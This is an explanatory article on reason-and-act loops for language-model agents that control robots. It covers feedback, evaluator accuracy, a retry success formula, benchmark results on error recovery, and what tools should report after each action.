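# Reason-and-act loops for language-model agents in the physical world: feedback, error recovery and reliability

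## The reason-and-act loop, and what changes when the tools move things

In a reason-and-act loop, a language model works in small steps and receives the result of each step before choosing the next. The model first writes a thought, a short note on the current situation and what to try. Then it issues an action, usually a tool call, which is a structured command such as `rotate(90)`. The harness, the software around the model, checks the command, runs it and returns an observation, which may be a line of text, a sensor reading or a camera image. The model uses the observation to decide what to do next. One pass through this cycle is a turn.

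Programmers mostly use such loops for work inside a computer, where the model edits a file, runs a test, reads the error message and edits again. The same cycle can control a machine. In *Robot-Use Agents*, Isola (2026) compares the arrangement to a puppet show with the language model as puppeteer, and points out that the robot may need no new hardware, only software that sends out sensor data and receives commands.

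### Thought, action and observation

The pattern is often called ReAct, a name that Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022) formed from "reason" and "act". *ReAct* expands the agent's set of actions, A, to A ∪ L, where L is the whole of language, and defines a thought as an action from L. A thought does not affect the environment, so no observation follows it. It only adds to the context, the running record that the model reads before every decision. If the context at step t is c and the model writes the thought a, the next context is (c, a). An action from A also enters the record, but it brings an observation with it. If a robot's model writes the thought "the cup is now in the gripper", that sentence enters the record, but writing it does not put the cup in the gripper.

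A robot also needs actions that only gather information. *One to rule them all* (Colombani, Ognibene and Boccignone, 2024) adapts ReAct to a humanoid called RoBee and divides its actions into two kinds. Skill actions move the body, while perception actions query a map or a sensor, which takes up a turn but disturbs nothing.

In pseudocode the loop comes to this:

```
context = [instruction, first observation]
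repeat:
    thought, call = model(context)       # reason, then pick one action
    if there is no call: stop            # nothing more to do
    observation = run(call)              # the harness acts and reports back
    context = context + [thought, call, observation]
```

A working harness adds safeguards, such as a limit on repeated failures, but the control flow stays about this short. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a slightly longer version that runs their system, Thea, on three different robots. Thea allows only one tool call per turn because the consequences of a physical action are hard to predict. Most of the difficulty of building such a loop for a robot is in `run(call)` and what it returns.

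An agent works in closed loop when it uses each result to choose the next action, as above. It works in open loop when it fixes the plan at the start and then carries it out without looking:

```
plan = model([instruction, first observation])
for call in plan:
    run(call)                            # whatever comes back goes unread
```

### A robot that rotates too little

In a made-up example, a four-legged robot at a corridor junction is told to face the side corridor, 90 degrees to its left, and walk three metres into it. The model writes that the corridor is to the left and calls `rotate(90)`, but the robot's feet slip. In the next camera frame, the corridor opening is still well left of centre, so the robot has turned only about 60 degrees. The model writes that it is about 30 degrees short and calls `rotate(30)`. It calls `walk(3)` only after the following frame shows the corridor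 straight ahead.

An open-loop agent would have sent the same first command and then `walk(3)`, because its plan doesn't depend on which way the robot ended up facing. The robot would set off 30 degrees away from the intended line. The agent would then report the task complete, even though the robot had finished 3 × sin 30° = 1.5 metres to one side of the line or, in most corridors, hit a wall first.

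The closed-loop agent did not need to know why the rotation fell short. Suppose the floor reduced every rotation by a third, including the corrections. The first 90-degree command would leave an error of 30 degrees, a 30-degree correction would leave 10, and the next would leave a little over 3, so each correction would divide the error by three. An open-loop agent could match this only if it knew the shortfall in advance and commanded 135 degrees, which would be wrong on a floor with a different shortfall.

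The trace follows a test in *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, July 2026), which used a simulated Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. The model orders a rotation, then must notice from the next frame that the robot stopped short and order the rest. Models differ in how well they notice this. Claude Opus 4.7, from the AI company Anthropic, scored 24 points higher on the task than its predecessor, Opus 4.6. Even when the code feeds each new frame back to the model, the loop can fail because the model misreads the frame, or reads it correctly but carries on without correcting the error.

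In an open-loop task from the same suite, the testers removed the camera and asked the model to list every command in advance, using an overhead map of an L-shaped hallway. Models generally struggled without practice. A few practice runs on the same hallway helped all of them, and Mythos Preview, the strongest model in the study overall, needed only one. On a longer course, neither Mythos Preview nor Opus 4.7 completed any trial, even after twenty practice runs. Berman and colleagues infer that the models had learned one particular sequence rather than how to plan in general.

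Those results came from models of early and mid-2026. By September, Isola wrote that the familiar doubts about using language models on robots (that they are too slow, poor at spatial reasoning and weak on cause and effect) were starting to weaken with newer models such as Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Astra. He still listed delay and reliability among the remaining limits.

### Skills, controllers and VLAs

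A command like `rotate(90)` depends on other software to move the robot. A language model takes seconds to answer, while a legged robot needs new motor commands many times a second to stay upright. A controller, fast software that turns a command into continuous motor movements, therefore handles the balancing. In the Go2 navigation tests, the model sent only speeds (forward, sideways and rotational) to a previously trained walking controller. Builders often give the model higher-level skills, ready-made abilities such as "pick" or "navigate", each of which appears to the model as a tool. *Agentic AI for Robot Control* (Lima, Vinci and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built this way. After a "pick" command, conventional robotics software chooses a grasp, plans a path for the arm and moves it. The language model, OpenAI's o3, only chooses skills and reads the results they return. A skill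 may also wrap a vision-language-action model, or VLA, a trained controller that maps camera images and an instruction directly to robot movements.

Results depend heavily on the level at which the model commands the robot. In July 2026, Berman and colleagues tested several models on simulated kitchen tasks. The models completed between 0 and 5.5% of the tasks when they directly commanded the movements of the robot's hand. Every model did much better when a VLA proposed the movements and the model could accept, change or replace them, though the VLA alone did better still on these standard tasks. A success rate for "a language model controlling a robot" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what the model was allowed to command.

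### Three systems from 2022

Three papers, all with authors at Google, developed the loop within about six months. Their systems differ in what the language model read after an action.

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, presented SayCan in April. It drove a one-armed mobile robot around an office kitchen, using skills such as "pick up the sponge" from a catalogue of 551. At each step a language model scored every available skill by how likely its description was as the next step of the task. Separately, a value function, a network trained to predict whether a skill will succeed, scored the same skill from the current camera image. SayCan multiplied the two:

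score = p(skill is a useful next step, given the instruction and the steps so far) × p(skill will succeed from here)

It ran the highest-scoring skill, added that skill's description to the list of steps, and repeated this until "done" scored highest.

The language model received only the instruction and its own list of chosen skills, with no picture or report from the kitchen. If the robot failed to pick up the sponge, "pick up the sponge" still went on the list. Ahn and colleagues acknowledged that the necessary feedback may be missing when a skill fails or the surroundings change. In the real kitchen, human raters found a valid plan for 81% of 101 instructions but a successful execution for only 60%. Wang and colleagues class SayCan as open loop. That is a little harsh, since the value functions used a new observation before every step, but nothing checked whether the previous step had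 worked.

*Inner Monologue* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2022) followed in July. It turned the results of actions into text and gave that text to the model. The text could be a report of whether the last skill had succeeded, a list or description of what was in view, or a person's answer to a question from the model. In one experiment, a real robot arm had to finish a stack of blocks and sort food from condiments. The arm was normally quite accurate, so the researchers added random errors of a few millimetres to its movements to create failures it would have to recover from.

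| What the model received | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| One list of objects, at the start | 20% |
| A new list of objects after each step | 45% |
| A success verdict after each step | 40% |
| Both after each step | 90% |

The new lists added objects that had been out of view at the start, and the verdicts prompted another attempt after a missed grasp, so the two together did much better than either alone. Each figure averages the two tasks, with only ten runs per task under deliberate disturbance, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

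In SayCan's kitchen, the same idea raised success from 30.8% to 60.4% over 120 trials, including some in which people interfered to make skills fail. SayCan completed at least half of the tasks in each group when nobody interfered, but with interference it completed 12.5% in one group and none in the other two, because it had no explicit way to retry a failed step. Part of the improvement, however, came from having a person tell the model which objects were present.

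ReAct, published in October, added free-form thoughts to the loop. Yao and colleagues credited Inner Monologue as the first closed loop of this kind, but objected that its "monologue" only reported on the surroundings and what remained to be done, leaving no room for other reasoning. ReAct let the model write any useful thought and, on longer tasks, also left the timing to the model. Agents with thoughts generally did better than agents that only acted. Engineers now apply the name ReAct to robot loops, but the paper used no robots. Its observations were all text, from a Wikipedia search tool, a text-based household game and a simulated shopping site.

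### What software supplies and the physical world does not

An agent in a text game types a command and gets a sentence back. Software generally works this way. Wang and colleagues identify two things that a coding agent gets automatically and a robot does not: a readable state of the world and a report of whether its last action worked.

The state of a software project is a set of files, which an agent can open and search to find exactly what they contain. A robot gets a stream of camera and depth images, perhaps thirty a second, each showing part of a room from one side. No record of the rest exists, so the builder has to construct one and keep it current. Lima and colleagues used an indoor robot that turns what its camera detects into short statements such as "the multimeter is on table 1". They warn the model in its instructions that these statements may be out of date as soon as the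 robot drives off or a person moves something.

Physical actions also have no built-in report of whether they succeeded. A program that finishes returns an exit code, which is zero for success, and usually prints an error message on failure. When a gripper closes, no message reports whether it closed on the cup, the rim of the cup or air. Many VLAs do not even signal that they have finished and keep producing movements. The harness therefore needs an evaluator, a component that judges whether an action achieved its intended result. Lima and colleagues have each skill return a line of text that reports either success or a brief diagnosis, such as an unreachable position. They warn that without this line, the model may produce a plausible but wrong explanation for a failure.

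Software feedback is also incomplete. An exit code of zero shows that a program ran without reporting an error, not that it did what the user wanted, and a test suite covers only the cases its writers thought of. Wang and colleagues grant that judging a whole task is hard in software too, but they claim that each software step returns its own result, while something has to judge whether even a single robot grasp succeeded.

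Physical actions also take time, and the world does not wait for them to finish. Lima and colleagues adapted their system to a farm robot and tried it in simulation. The model could check for events only between actions. If the battery ran low just after the robot had set off for a distant point, the robot kept driving away from its charger until it arrived. (The rotating robot has a related problem if its camera frame arrives late and shows a heading it no longer has.)

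A tool that wraps a trained controller also succeeds only some of the time, so the same call on the same cup may work once and fail the next time. The text-search command `grep`, by contrast, does the same thing on every call, and an agent has nothing to learn about it from experience. Rerunning a crashed program unchanged usually produces the same crash, whereas a second attempt at a missed grasp can succeed with no change of plan. Because results vary, one successful grasp is weak evidence that the tool works.

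Some physical actions are also irreversible. A programmer can confine a coding agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off environment, and restore the old files if something goes wrong. Yao and colleagues could let their model press "buy" freely because no real order went through. A robot at work has no such protection. In one trial by Lima and colleagues, the robot had to carry an open box with a multimeter inside to another table, and it was not allowed to put anything down on a surface it had not inspected. Its camera was at the end of its arm, so tilting the arm to inspect the table while holding the box would have tipped the multimeter out. The model correctly sent the robot to inspect the table before fetching the box. In the other order, the next observation would have shown the mistake only after the multimeter had fallen. For actions like this, the check has to come before the movement. Thea's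 harness, for example, takes a fresh reading of the distances to nearby obstacles before the base moves, and it can shorten or block the command regardless of what the model has decided.

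## How much detecting and retrying can raise success

A harness does not improve a robot's individual skills. A "pick" skill that works on 80% of attempts still works on 80% when a language model calls it through a loop. Wang and colleagues, who built Thea, therefore ask why the whole system should become more reliable when none of its parts does. They answer with a formula for the effect of checking each step and repeating any that fail.

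### The formula

Take a task of n steps, where step i works with probability pᵢ. An open-loop agent completes the task only if every step works the first time:

P(open loop) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Five steps at 0.8 each give 0.8⁵ = 0.33, and ten give 0.11.

Now suppose an evaluator judges every attempt, and the harness repeats a step whenever the verdict is "failed", up to k attempts in total. The evaluator is right with probability α, whether the attempt worked or not. Each attempt then has four possible outcomes, shown here for p = 0.8 and α = 0.93:

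| The attempt | The verdict | Probability | What the harness does |
|---|---|---|---|
| worked | "worked" | pα = 0.744 | moves on, correctly |
| worked | "failed" | p(1 − α) = 0.056 | repeats a finished step |
| failed | "failed" | (1 − p)α = 0.186 | repeats, correctly |
| failed | "worked" | (1 − p)(1 − α) = 0.014 | moves on with the step undone |

Every "failed" verdict leads to another attempt, so the probability of a repeat is

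r = p(1 − α) + (1 − p)α = 0.056 + 0.186 = 0.242

For the step to end in a real success on attempt j, the first j − 1 attempts must all lead to repeats, which has probability r^(j−1), and attempt j must both work and pass, which has probability pα. Adding these up for j = 1 to k gives a geometric series:

p* = pα(1 + r + r² + … + r^(k−1)) = pα(1 − r^k)/(1 − r)

With up to five attempts, each step succeeds with probability 0.744 × 1.318 = 0.981. Five such steps all succeed with probability 0.981⁵ = 0.91, against 0.33 in open loop. Most of the gain comes from allowing a second attempt per step, which raises success on the whole task to 0.67. Allowing a third raises it to 0.85. The factor 1.318 is also the average number of attempts per step, so on these assumptions the robot performs only about a third more actions than in open loop.

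More attempts cannot raise the figure much further. As k grows, r^k approaches 0 and p* approaches pα/(1 − r), which is 0.982 here. This limit is the share of accepted attempts that worked, and only a better evaluator can change it. A perfect evaluator (α = 1) would give 1 − (1 − p)^k, or 0.9997. Random guessing (α = ½) would give p(1 − 2^−k), which is always below p, the success rate without a loop.

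The limit on attempts may also tighten as tasks get longer. *Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on agents in general, considers a fixed total number of retries shared across all steps. A total of 25 attempts allows five per step in a five-step task but only one per step in a 25-step task, where the advantage predicted by the formula disappears.

For simplicity, Wang and colleagues assume that each retry is an independent draw with the same chance of success and that the plan stays fixed. They call both assumptions conservative, because a well-designed harness diagnoses why an attempt failed, adapts the next one, and changes the plan when the room differs from the model's prediction. By that reasoning, the formula gives a lower bound on the benefit, but whether it does depends on how the failures arise. The single number α also does not distinguish between two kinds of mistake.

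### Two kinds of wrong verdict

A false success and a false failure have very different consequences, so they need separate rates. Let s be the share of real successes that the evaluator recognises and c the share of real failures that it catches. The same derivation then gives

p* = ps(1 − r^k)/(1 − r), with r = p(1 − s) + (1 − p)c

In the test of Thea's evaluator, s was 100% and c was 93.3%. The 0.93 in the worked case is an average that also includes actions still in progress, which the formula doesn't cover. The table changes one assumption at a time. In every row, the skill works on 80% of first attempts, and every row except the first allows up to five attempts per step.

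| Assumption | One step | Five steps |
|---|---|---|
| No checking | 0.800 | 0.33 |
| 93% of all verdicts are right | 0.981 | 0.91 |
| Every success recognised, 93.3% of failures caught | 0.983 | 0.92 |
| 93.3% of successes recognised, every failure caught | 0.999 | 0.99 |
| The same, but repeating a finished step ruins it for good | 0.933 | 0.71 |
| No wrong verdicts, but one step in ten is impossible from where the robot stands | 0.900 | 0.59 |

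Separating false successes from false failures changes the result for the paper's own case only from 0.91 to 0.92, because false successes account for nearly all the loss. When the evaluator passes a failed step, the robot moves on and never returns to it, while a false failure only uses up an attempt. The 0.92 is imprecise because the test contained only 30 failures. The evaluator missed two of them, which is compatible with a true miss rate of 20%. At that rate, five steps would succeed with probability 0.78.

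Setting the evaluator to answer "failed" whenever it is in doubt, as the formula implies a builder should, is safe only if repeating a finished action does no harm. With a robot, it often does. Suppose a robot has picked up a cup but the gripper hides it from the camera. The evaluator reports a failure, the model calls "pick" again, the gripper opens, and the cup falls. Similarly, repeating a successful `rotate(90)` leaves a robot facing backwards, and a second press on a power button switches the appliance off again. The formula ignores this harm because it gives every repeat the same 0.8 chance of success as the first attempt. If repeating a finished step always spoiled it beyond repair, the 0.99 in the table would drop to 0.71 with the same evaluator.

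Software agents have the same problem when a reply gets lost. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) point out that a missing reply is not evidence of failure, because the other system may have carried out the request before the reply was lost. They cite UndoBench, a benchmark in which agents that retried after a lost confirmation duplicated the effect in 53% of trials. In another benchmark, attaching a unique key to each request, so that the receiving service could recognise a repeat, cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. Robots have no such service to discard a second push or pour, but builders can offer commands that name an end state. A robot can safely repeat "face the side corridor", whereas repeating "turn 90 degrees left" would turn it too far.

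The formula also assumes that the agent can try again after every real failure, but some failures, such as dropping a glass, can't be retried. Wang, Wen and colleagues sketch a model that includes such failures. It has three states: clean, contaminated by an error, and irreversibly failed. At each step, a clean run picks up an error with probability 0.03, and a contaminated run fails for good with probability 0.05. If the agent never recovers from contamination, it has about a 0.1 chance of surviving 100 steps. If it recovers with probability 0.25 per step, the chance is about 0.6. The numbers are illustrative, but unlike the retry formula, the model takes into account that an error has to be noticed before it becomes permanent, so detecting it late may help little.

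### Failures that repeat

The last row of the table concerns the assumption that retries are independent. Retrying may work if a gripper slips at random, but not if the arm cannot reach the shelf. Suppose one step in ten is impossible from the robot's current position, and the other nine work 89% of the time. The average success rate per step is still 0.8 and the open-loop result is still 0.33, so neither figure shows that some steps are impossible. But however good the detector is, repeating the command unchanged cannot raise the success rate above 0.9 for one step, or 0.9⁵ = 0.59 for five.

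A builder can check whether failures are independent by recording how often second and third attempts work. If they were independent, each attempt would work 80% of the time. In the example, the second attempt works only 44% of the time and the third 9%, because the steps still failing by then are mostly the impossible ones. A better evaluator would not raise the five-step limit of 0.59, since the calculation already assumes a perfect one. If the loop moved the robot after a failure, and this made half of the impossible steps possible, the limit would rise to 0.77.

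Retrying also gives an imperfect evaluator more chances to accept a failure. *Bounded Loops* (2026), a paper on software harnesses, observes that a retry loop presents the same case to the same evaluator until the evaluator accepts it. One wrong verdict is therefore enough to let a bad result through. If the evaluator wrongly accepts a failure with probability x, the chance that it does so at least once in m attempts is 1 − (1 − x)^m. With Thea's 6.7% and five attempts at an impossible step, the loop would report a false success 29% of the time. This calculation assumes that errors are independent across attempts. An evaluator that relies on a camera with the same blocked view each time might be wrong on every attempt or on none.

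Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LEAF*, tested how much retrying helps when failures repeat. Their November benchmark has 40 simulated tasks for a robot arm and distinguishes slips from traps. A slip, such as a missed grasp, usually goes away if the robot repeats the action. In a trap, the obvious approach fails every time. One task has a lock that opens only anticlockwise, and another has a card too thin to pinch from above, which the robot must first slide to the edge of a board. Most of the tasks could be reset after a failure, and on those the researchers compared retries by a fresh agent with no record of the earlier attempt with retries by the same agent with its full history. The simulator checked whether each attempt had succeeded, so which tasks were retried did not depend on any mistaken verdicts.

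| Model | First attempt | Three attempts, if independent | Three attempts, no memory | Three attempts, with history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 45% | 83% | 62% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44% | 82% | 58% | 79% |

The "if independent" column applies 1 − (1 − p)³ to the first-attempt rate p, which gives the success rate expected from three independent attempts. Without history, both models fell more than 20 points short of that rate. With history, Opus 5.5 came close to it and GPT-6 Astra slightly exceeded it. Of the 57 cases that Opus 5.5 failed on the first attempt, retries without history recovered 14 and retries with history recovered 36.

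Xie and colleagues chose tasks that blind repetition cannot solve, so a robot doing ordinary household work should lose less than this. Still, the results make it hard to call the Thea formula a general lower bound. Even two of the strongest models of late 2026 roughly matched the success rate expected from independent retries only when they had a record of their earlier attempts. Models with the record did not always use it. In one task, a weighted card tipped off a shelf when the agent slid out the wrong end, and GPT-6 Astra and Opus 5.5 slid out the same end in 10 of 11 retries. In another, boxes stacked on an empty carton collapsed, and the stack collapsed again on the next attempt in 15 of 17 cases across four models. The agents usually adjusted the speed or position slightly but kept the choice that had caused the failure.

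Coding agents show the same shortfall. In *Why Retrying Fails*, Yang (2026) examines published scores for an agent that solved 33.2% of its problems on the first try. If the attempts had been statistically independent, five of them would have raised that to 86.7%, but the agent reached 49.5%, even though each attempt started fresh. Yang attributes this gap to some problems being too hard for the agent. For a second agent, which made consecutive attempts at the same problem, Yang blames the failed attempts left in its context and recommends clearing them before every retry. The evidence for this is weak, because Yang fits the one unknown in the model to a single score from the vendor, and hard problems could produce the same gap. In the robot tasks of Xie and colleagues, clearing the record made recovery much worse.

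### From single skills to whole tasks

In *Cracking Mobile Manipulation*, a Peking University-led study separate from Thea, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how success falls when a robot has to chain its skills. They trained a VLA for RoboCasa365, a simulated household benchmark, and it succeeded on 80% of single-skill tasks. They then ran it five times on each of 20 longer tasks, which had 2 to 15 subtasks and required the robot to move between work areas. The robot completed the task in 19 of the 100 runs.

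Compounding explains only part of the drop. As a reference, Wang, Li and colleagues worked out what would happen if every subtask succeeded independently with probability 0.8:

| Tasks | Expected at 0.8 per subtask | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| 13 tasks with 2–4 subtasks | 49.6% | 23.1% |
| 7 tasks with 5–15 subtasks | 25.0% | 11.4% |
| All 20 | 41.0% | 19.0% |

The expected figures assume no retries, but this robot could retry. After each call to the VLA, a language model, Kimi K3, looked at the new scene and decided whether to continue, try again or move on to the next subtask. If each subtask had reached the 0.981 success rate in Thea's worked case, the robot would have completed about 92% of the runs. It completed 19%, which corresponds to a uniform success rate of only about 0.64 per subtask, even with retries included.

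The likely reason for such a low figure is that the 80% does not carry over to the longer tasks. In a chain, each skill starts from wherever the previous one left the robot and the objects, and someone or something has to choose the right skill. Correlation between steps does not by itself explain the figure, because failures that cluster in bad runs can raise a chain's success above the simple product, as *Grounded Scaling* points out. If every step failed in one run out of five and succeeded in the rest, a five-step task at 0.8 per step would succeed 80% of the time rather than 33%.

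The study's breakdown of the 81 failed runs supports this. For each run, the researchers looked for the earliest error that the robot never corrected and that kept it from finishing. An AI system proposed the causes and human reviewers checked them. In a sample of 30 runs, three reviewers all agreed on 26.

- Manipulation, such as a misaligned grasp or a misplaced object, caused 43 failures (53.1%).
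- Navigation and base positioning caused 21 (25.9%). Often the robot reached the right part of the room but stopped where its arm could not do the next job.
- Task planning caused 17 (21.0%). The model chose the wrong target, or lost track of what it had already done.

The retry formula assumes the plan is correct, so it doesn't account for planning errors. Assuming a fixed plan is therefore not always conservative, because a model that can revise its plan can also revise it wrongly. If the task called for the plate but the revised plan says to pick up the bowl, an evaluator that only checks whether the robot picked up the bowl won't detect the error.

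A poor base position is the real-world counterpart of the impossible step. Wang, Li and colleagues added a tool that measured the distance to the target before each manipulation. The robot could proceed if the target was within 0.75 metres, shifted its base slightly if it was between 0.75 metres and 1 metre away, and planned a new place to stand if it was farther. Demonstrations and a visual memory had already raised success from 19% to 29%. The positioning tool raised it to 40%, the largest gain from any single addition and the only one clearly larger than chance. The VLA was unchanged and the robot could already retry, so the improvement came from retrying from a different position. A final tool for correcting the gripper's position brought success to 47%, and the complete system reached 49% on new room layouts, against 18% for the original. Even so, 47% is roughly what a success rate of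 0.83 per subtask would give without retries, far below the 0.981 of the worked case.

The formula also assumes that a finished step stays finished. Xie and colleagues checked this on 13 of their tasks, in which the simulator logged each completed part. Later movements undid an earlier part in 36% of attempts by Opus 5.5 and in about half of those by GPT-6 Astra, for example when the arm knocked a block off its mark while closing a lid. The models they analysed restored everything they had lost in at most a third of the attempts where this happened. They rarely rechecked a part of the plan after marking it as done. An evaluator that judges each action only once, right after it ends, would have correctly approved the block's placement but missed its later displacement.

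## What a tool should report after each action

Retries worked far better when the models could read what had happened on earlier attempts. How much a model can learn from a failure depends on what the tool call returns, and the builder of the harness chooses that. Take a made-up case in which a robot arm reaches down for a cup, one finger lands on the rim and stops the arm early, and the gripper closes on air. The harness could return any of the following, alone or together:

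| Report | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Bare status | "Failed" | Whether the arm moved at all |
| Error with a cause | "Failed: no object in gripper" | How far off the grasp was |
| Requested against measured movement | "Lower by 120 mm: lowered by 85 mm" | What stopped the arm |
| Camera image | A frame with the cup beside the gripper | Exact distances |
| Depth | "Rim of the cup: 0.41 m from the camera" | Whether a grasp there would hold |
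| Heading, for a robot that walks or drives | "Facing 60 degrees" | Where the robot is standing |
| Record of earlier attempts | "Third miss at this position" | What to try instead |

Many systems combine several of these. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026), a survey, lists what recent robot agents receive while they work, which is often a combination of camera images, the robot's measured state and an execution status. The options also differ in how much the harness interprets the data before reporting it. "No object in gripper" is a conclusion and may be wrong. "Lowered by 85 mm" is a reading from the arm's joint sensors, which the model then has to interpret.

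### Typed skills and short diagnostics

The system that Lima and colleagues built at DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, relies mostly on text. The model, o3, has one tool for changing the world, `act(action, params)`. The action must be one of eight labels, such as "navigate", "perceive", "pick" or "insert", and the parameters are a list of strings. The schema for these calls allows no extra fields, so the model can't add an option, such as "grip gently", that the software doesn't support. Each skill has a docstring, a short description of its parameters, what must be true beforehand and what should change afterwards.

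If the model supplies an invalid parameter, the software returns its error message directly so that the model can correct the call. If the call was valid but the robot failed, the harness finds the reason in the robot's logs and shortens it to a diagnostic such as "infeasible grasp" or "unreachable pose". The feedback needs to distinguish these cases because a misspelled table name calls for a new command, while an unreachable position may call for moving the robot. *RobotWorld* (2026), a benchmark for robot agents, returns the number of completed steps along with any error, which distinguishes a rejected command from one that ran but missed its target.

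Lima and colleagues warn from experience that a model without such diagnostics may invent causes. They demonstrated the system in a handful of scenarios but did not test it with the diagnostics removed.

*From Natural Language Intent to Executable Control* (2026) makes a comparison of this kind for planning software, using language models to plan for machines with several components. The full version's feedback located and explained each fault, and its success rate was 76.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 87.9% with GPT-5 and 81.4% with Qwen3.7-Plus. A version that reported only that an error had occurred had the second-lowest success rate of the four tested. However, these faults arose while software was checking plans and building controllers from them, so the software could identify exactly what had failed. A robot's motion planner can likewise detect when a position is out of reach, but it has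 no log entry explaining why a cup slid out of the gripper.

Some facts never reach the model. The robot used by Lima and colleagues cannot directly sense whether its gripper is holding anything, so a "success" from the "pick" skill is weaker evidence than it looks. Lima and colleagues tell the model in advance which facts come from sensors and which it has to keep track of itself.

### Requested against measured movement

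Even when the harness can't explain a failure, it can usually report how far the arm got. *Auriga Technical Report* (StellarEdge AI, 2026) describes a harness built around comparing planned and actual movement, tested in simulation with GPT-6 Astra. The model describes a whole sequence, such as approach, close, lift, carry and release, and the harness works out the path before anything moves. After each movement, the harness compares the gripper's actual position with the planned one and stops the robot if they differ by more than a tolerance, by default 10 mm or about 9 degrees. The model then receives a new camera view and a receipt showing which movement failed, by how much, and which later movements did not run.

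In the report's example, a gripper finger lands on the rim of a basket as the arm lowers an object into it. The receipt shows only how far the movement missed its target, so the model has to find the rim in the image. The robot stops at the failed movement, before the gripper opens, so the model can lift the object clear and try again.

Comparing positions reveals contact but not slipping, since an arm can still follow its path after dropping the object. Auriga's receipts therefore also include the measured gripper opening. A nearly closed gripper after a grasp suggests that the fingers missed the object, which a camera may not show because the fingers often hide the object. The model can also schedule a pause after a delicate step to get a fresh view. The developers tried pausing after every gripper action, but this broke long tasks into too many pieces.

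With Auriga, GPT-6 Astra completed 57.7% of episodes on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot, compared with 22.5% with the benchmark's reference harness. The two harnesses differ in many ways, including how long the model was set to reason, so the result does not show how much the receipts contributed.

Sometimes a program can make better use of such a report than the language model can. In *Toward Agentic Robotics* (Lai, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a Google-led study of more than 470,000 simulated runs, language models wrote programs that read the gripper state and object positions themselves and retried immediately. These did far better than programs that ran a fixed sequence. A trained controller may not be able to use the same information without further training. In *RoboThink* (2026), a language model compared commanded with actual motion and gave feedback to Fast-WAM,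 a trained controller. The researchers had made the controller's movements drift in two different ways. Its success rates under the two kinds of drift were 9% and 42% without feedback, and fell to 0% and 16% when the researchers simply added the feedback to its instruction. After they trained the controller to use the feedback, the rates rose to 87% and 84%.

### Removing one kind of information at a time

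Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier LLMs Enter the World of Robotics*, came closest to measuring what each kind of report contributes. They built a harness, Agent2Act, to compare four models on RoboColiseum, a simulated benchmark on which GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored almost equally overall. Each turn runs as follows:

1. The model receives current images, the measured positions of the joints and gripper, and a short history. It can ask for depth readings, to which the simulator adds noise.
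2. It proposes several target positions for the hand in order of preference, along with gripper commands and the result it expects to see.
3. The harness tests whether the arm can reach each target and carries out the highest-ranked one that passes. If none passes, it returns the reasons.
4. After a limited number of steps, the model gets new images and a summary of requested against observed movement.

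The researchers then changed one component at a time and ran GPT-6 Astra on ten tasks, mostly picking up a specified object. The table shows the average number of decisions and steps per task. A decision is one proposal by the model, including rejected proposals, and a step is one small movement command to the robot.

| Configuration | Tasks completed | Decisions | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 9 of 10 | 16.7 | 119 |
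| No summary of requested against observed movement | 8 of 10 | 35.6 | 146 |
| No depth | 8 of 10 | 21.0 | 158 |
| No gripper geometry | 7 of 10 | 51.6 | 187 |
| No check of where the first target falls in the image | 8 of 10 | 43.7 | 119 |
| Unreachable targets approximated, not rejected | 10 of 10 | 46.9 | 160 |
| Model sets joint angles, not hand positions | 8 of 10 | similar | 254 |

Without the movement summary, the average time per task rose from 32.5 to 58.3 minutes. The model still had its earlier request and the measured position in its context, so it could have subtracted one from the other to find the shortfall. This suggests that it is worth having the harness do the subtraction.

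Gripper geometry is background information rather than feedback, but it affects how a model can use a report of a missed grasp. It includes the gripper's dimensions, the directions in which it points and closes, and advice on where the fingers should make contact. Without this information, the model tended to keep the same gripper orientation after a failed grasp, and the average time rose to 68.3 minutes. In a separate trial with a many-jointed robot hand, GPT-6 Astra couldn't get a stable grip on a bowl, even though the researchers supplied the positions of the fingers and palm and the outlines of the objects.

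The row on unreachable targets compares two kinds of feedback. In the full system, the harness rejects such a target and returns a reason, whereas in the variant the arm moves as close as it can and the model corrects the remaining error from the next observation. The variant completed all ten tasks but needed nearly three times as many decisions.

Each task ran once per configuration, so the differences in success are weak evidence. Removing the movement summary changed the outcome of one task, which was to pick out a block by its shape, and removing gripper geometry changed two. If a removal had no real effect and any change in outcome were equally likely to be a gain or a loss, two changes would both be losses a quarter of the time. The increases in decisions also come from single runs, though they look more convincing. The 35.6 amounts to 189 extra decisions over ten tasks, which a few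 stuck runs could account for. Every comparison also uses the same ten runs of the full system. If those runs happened to take unusually few decisions, each removal would appear to add more decisions than it did.

### Measurements and pictures

Berman and colleagues tested more kinds of visual information, with far more trials. Their *Claude plays robotics* suite, published by Anthropic in July 2026, covers twelve models from five companies. The models controlled a simulated humanoid, a robot arm, simple systems such as a pendulum, and a simulated four-legged Go2, with some informal runs on a real Go2. Depending on the test, a model commanded motors or hand movements directly, wrote a control program, trained its own controller, or steered an already trained one. The eleven navigation tasks with the simulated Go2 include walking to a marked table, finding a way through a maze, and returning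 to the start from memory. Each model had 100 trials of these tasks per condition.

To find out whether poor perception was holding the models back, the researchers added visual and directional aids:

| Aid | What the model received | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Compass | The robot's heading in degrees, as text | Helped every configuration |
| Crosshair | A green mark at the centre of the view | Close to none |
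| Depth heatmap | See-through colours showing distance | Close to none, slightly harmful for stronger models |
| Third-person camera | A view from behind and above, replacing the forward view | −3.6 points for Opus 4.6, +5.8 for Opus 4.7, +10.7 for Mythos Preview |
| Depth map or labelled object outlines, for the arm | An extra picture of the scene | Close to none |
| Cursor, for the arm | A mark the model can move, then query for the object and distance at that point | Large gain for every model |

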